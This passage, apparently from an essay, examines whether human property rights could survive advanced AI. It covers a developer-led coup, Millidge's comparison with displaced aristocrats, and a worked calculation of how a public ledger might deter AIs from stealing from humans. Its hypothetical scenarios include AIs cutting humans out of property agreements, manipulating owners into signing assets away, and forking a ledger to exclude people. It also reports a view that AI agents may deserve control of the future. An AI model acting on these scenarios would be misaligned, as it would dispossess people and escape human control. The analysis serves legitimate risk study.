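Some people expect property to survive so well that shares in an AI company will one day buy moons or galaxies. Sceptics answer that property has always depended on someone's power to defend it, and that a superintelligent AI would have no more reason to honour a share certificate than the Spanish had to leave the Aztecs their gold. AIs might respect one another's property because fighting wastes resources, but they could leave humans out of that agreement. Even an AI that formally respected human ownership might persuade people to sign everything away. And an AI that cared about people might see no reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth happened to exist when it took over.

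A more hopeful reply is that people would lose everything to an AI that ignored human wishes, but might keep their property if AIs follow their developers' written instructions. Those instructions would probably tell AIs to serve their users and obey the law. A company head who wanted to replace them with "obey me" would need help from his own staff, and would risk resignations, leaks and prison. Many of the people who could stop him are rich and want property rights to survive. The new economy might then grow out of the old one, with money and shares still valid.

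But a whole company could agree to serve itself at everyone else's expense, and its heads can appoint loyal people to important positions. A coup also needs far fewer supporters than there are owners to rob. If the hopeful reply is right, owners keep their property because of what the AIs' instructions say and who may change them. Owners would then depend on the loyalty of enforcers again, even if they held private keys.

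### Owners who kept their land and lost their place

People could lose most of their influence even if every AI obeyed the law. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (Millidge, 2024) compares people who hope to live off an AI economy with the landowning aristocrats of the eighteenth century. When the Industrial Revolution began, the aristocrats owned most of the capital, controlled politics, and were well placed to make the huge investments that industry needed. Within one or two centuries they had become minor figures, in many countries without any violence.

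Industrialists who started with far less than the landowners soon overtook them. Millidge attributes this partly to a change in what counted as capital. Land gave a steady return, while factories and railways were riskier but could grow much faster. AI may likewise create new kinds of capital, such as AI systems and computing power, that outgrow what people own today.

Ana can buy a fund that owns a little of every listed company, just as an aristocrat could have bought railway shares. The fund would protect her as long as the new capital is for sale. But an agent that owns itself and pays for its own growth may never sell shares.

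A commenter on *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* doubted that such a peaceful decline would be bad, arguing that AI agents might deserve control of the future as much as human children do. Someone who accepts this view of whose interests count might not mind a falling human share, but would still want people to keep enough to live on.

### What a public ledger adds

Assadi's argument works only if other AIs find out about a theft, which a public ledger could make more likely. Suppose AIs would lose 30 per cent of their wealth if a theft from humans became known, and humans own 11 per cent. If a secret theft has a 20 per cent chance of discovery, the expected loss is only 6 per cent, so the theft is profitable. On a ledger that everyone can read, discovery is almost certain, so the expected loss rises to nearly 30 per cent and the theft is no longer profitable.

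Only some thefts are visible on the ledger. If validators freeze people's coins or move them without signatures, everyone who runs a node can see that the rules have changed. But a payment that a robot forces an owner to sign looks like any other payment. The ledger also shows nothing unusual when somebody takes the owner's house or cuts off their electricity.

A ledger also gives AIs an obvious list of existing property claims to agree on, which they need if they want secure property but distrust one another. Any new division would start an argument about who should get what, but every node already has the same record of who controls which coins. That record includes people's coins, and since its addresses don't carry names, an AI that wants to cancel human claims can't easily tell which ones they are. Marino and Juels treat this difficulty in telling agents from people as a danger, but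 it could also protect human owners.

Trusted hardware would weaken that protection. An agent can use it to prove that a program holds its key, which Ana can't do. The AIs could announce a fork of the ledger that will include only the coins of holders who supply such a proof. They would then have a shared record without any humans on it. People could still use the old ledger to show what they had lost, but that wouldn't force anyone to return it.
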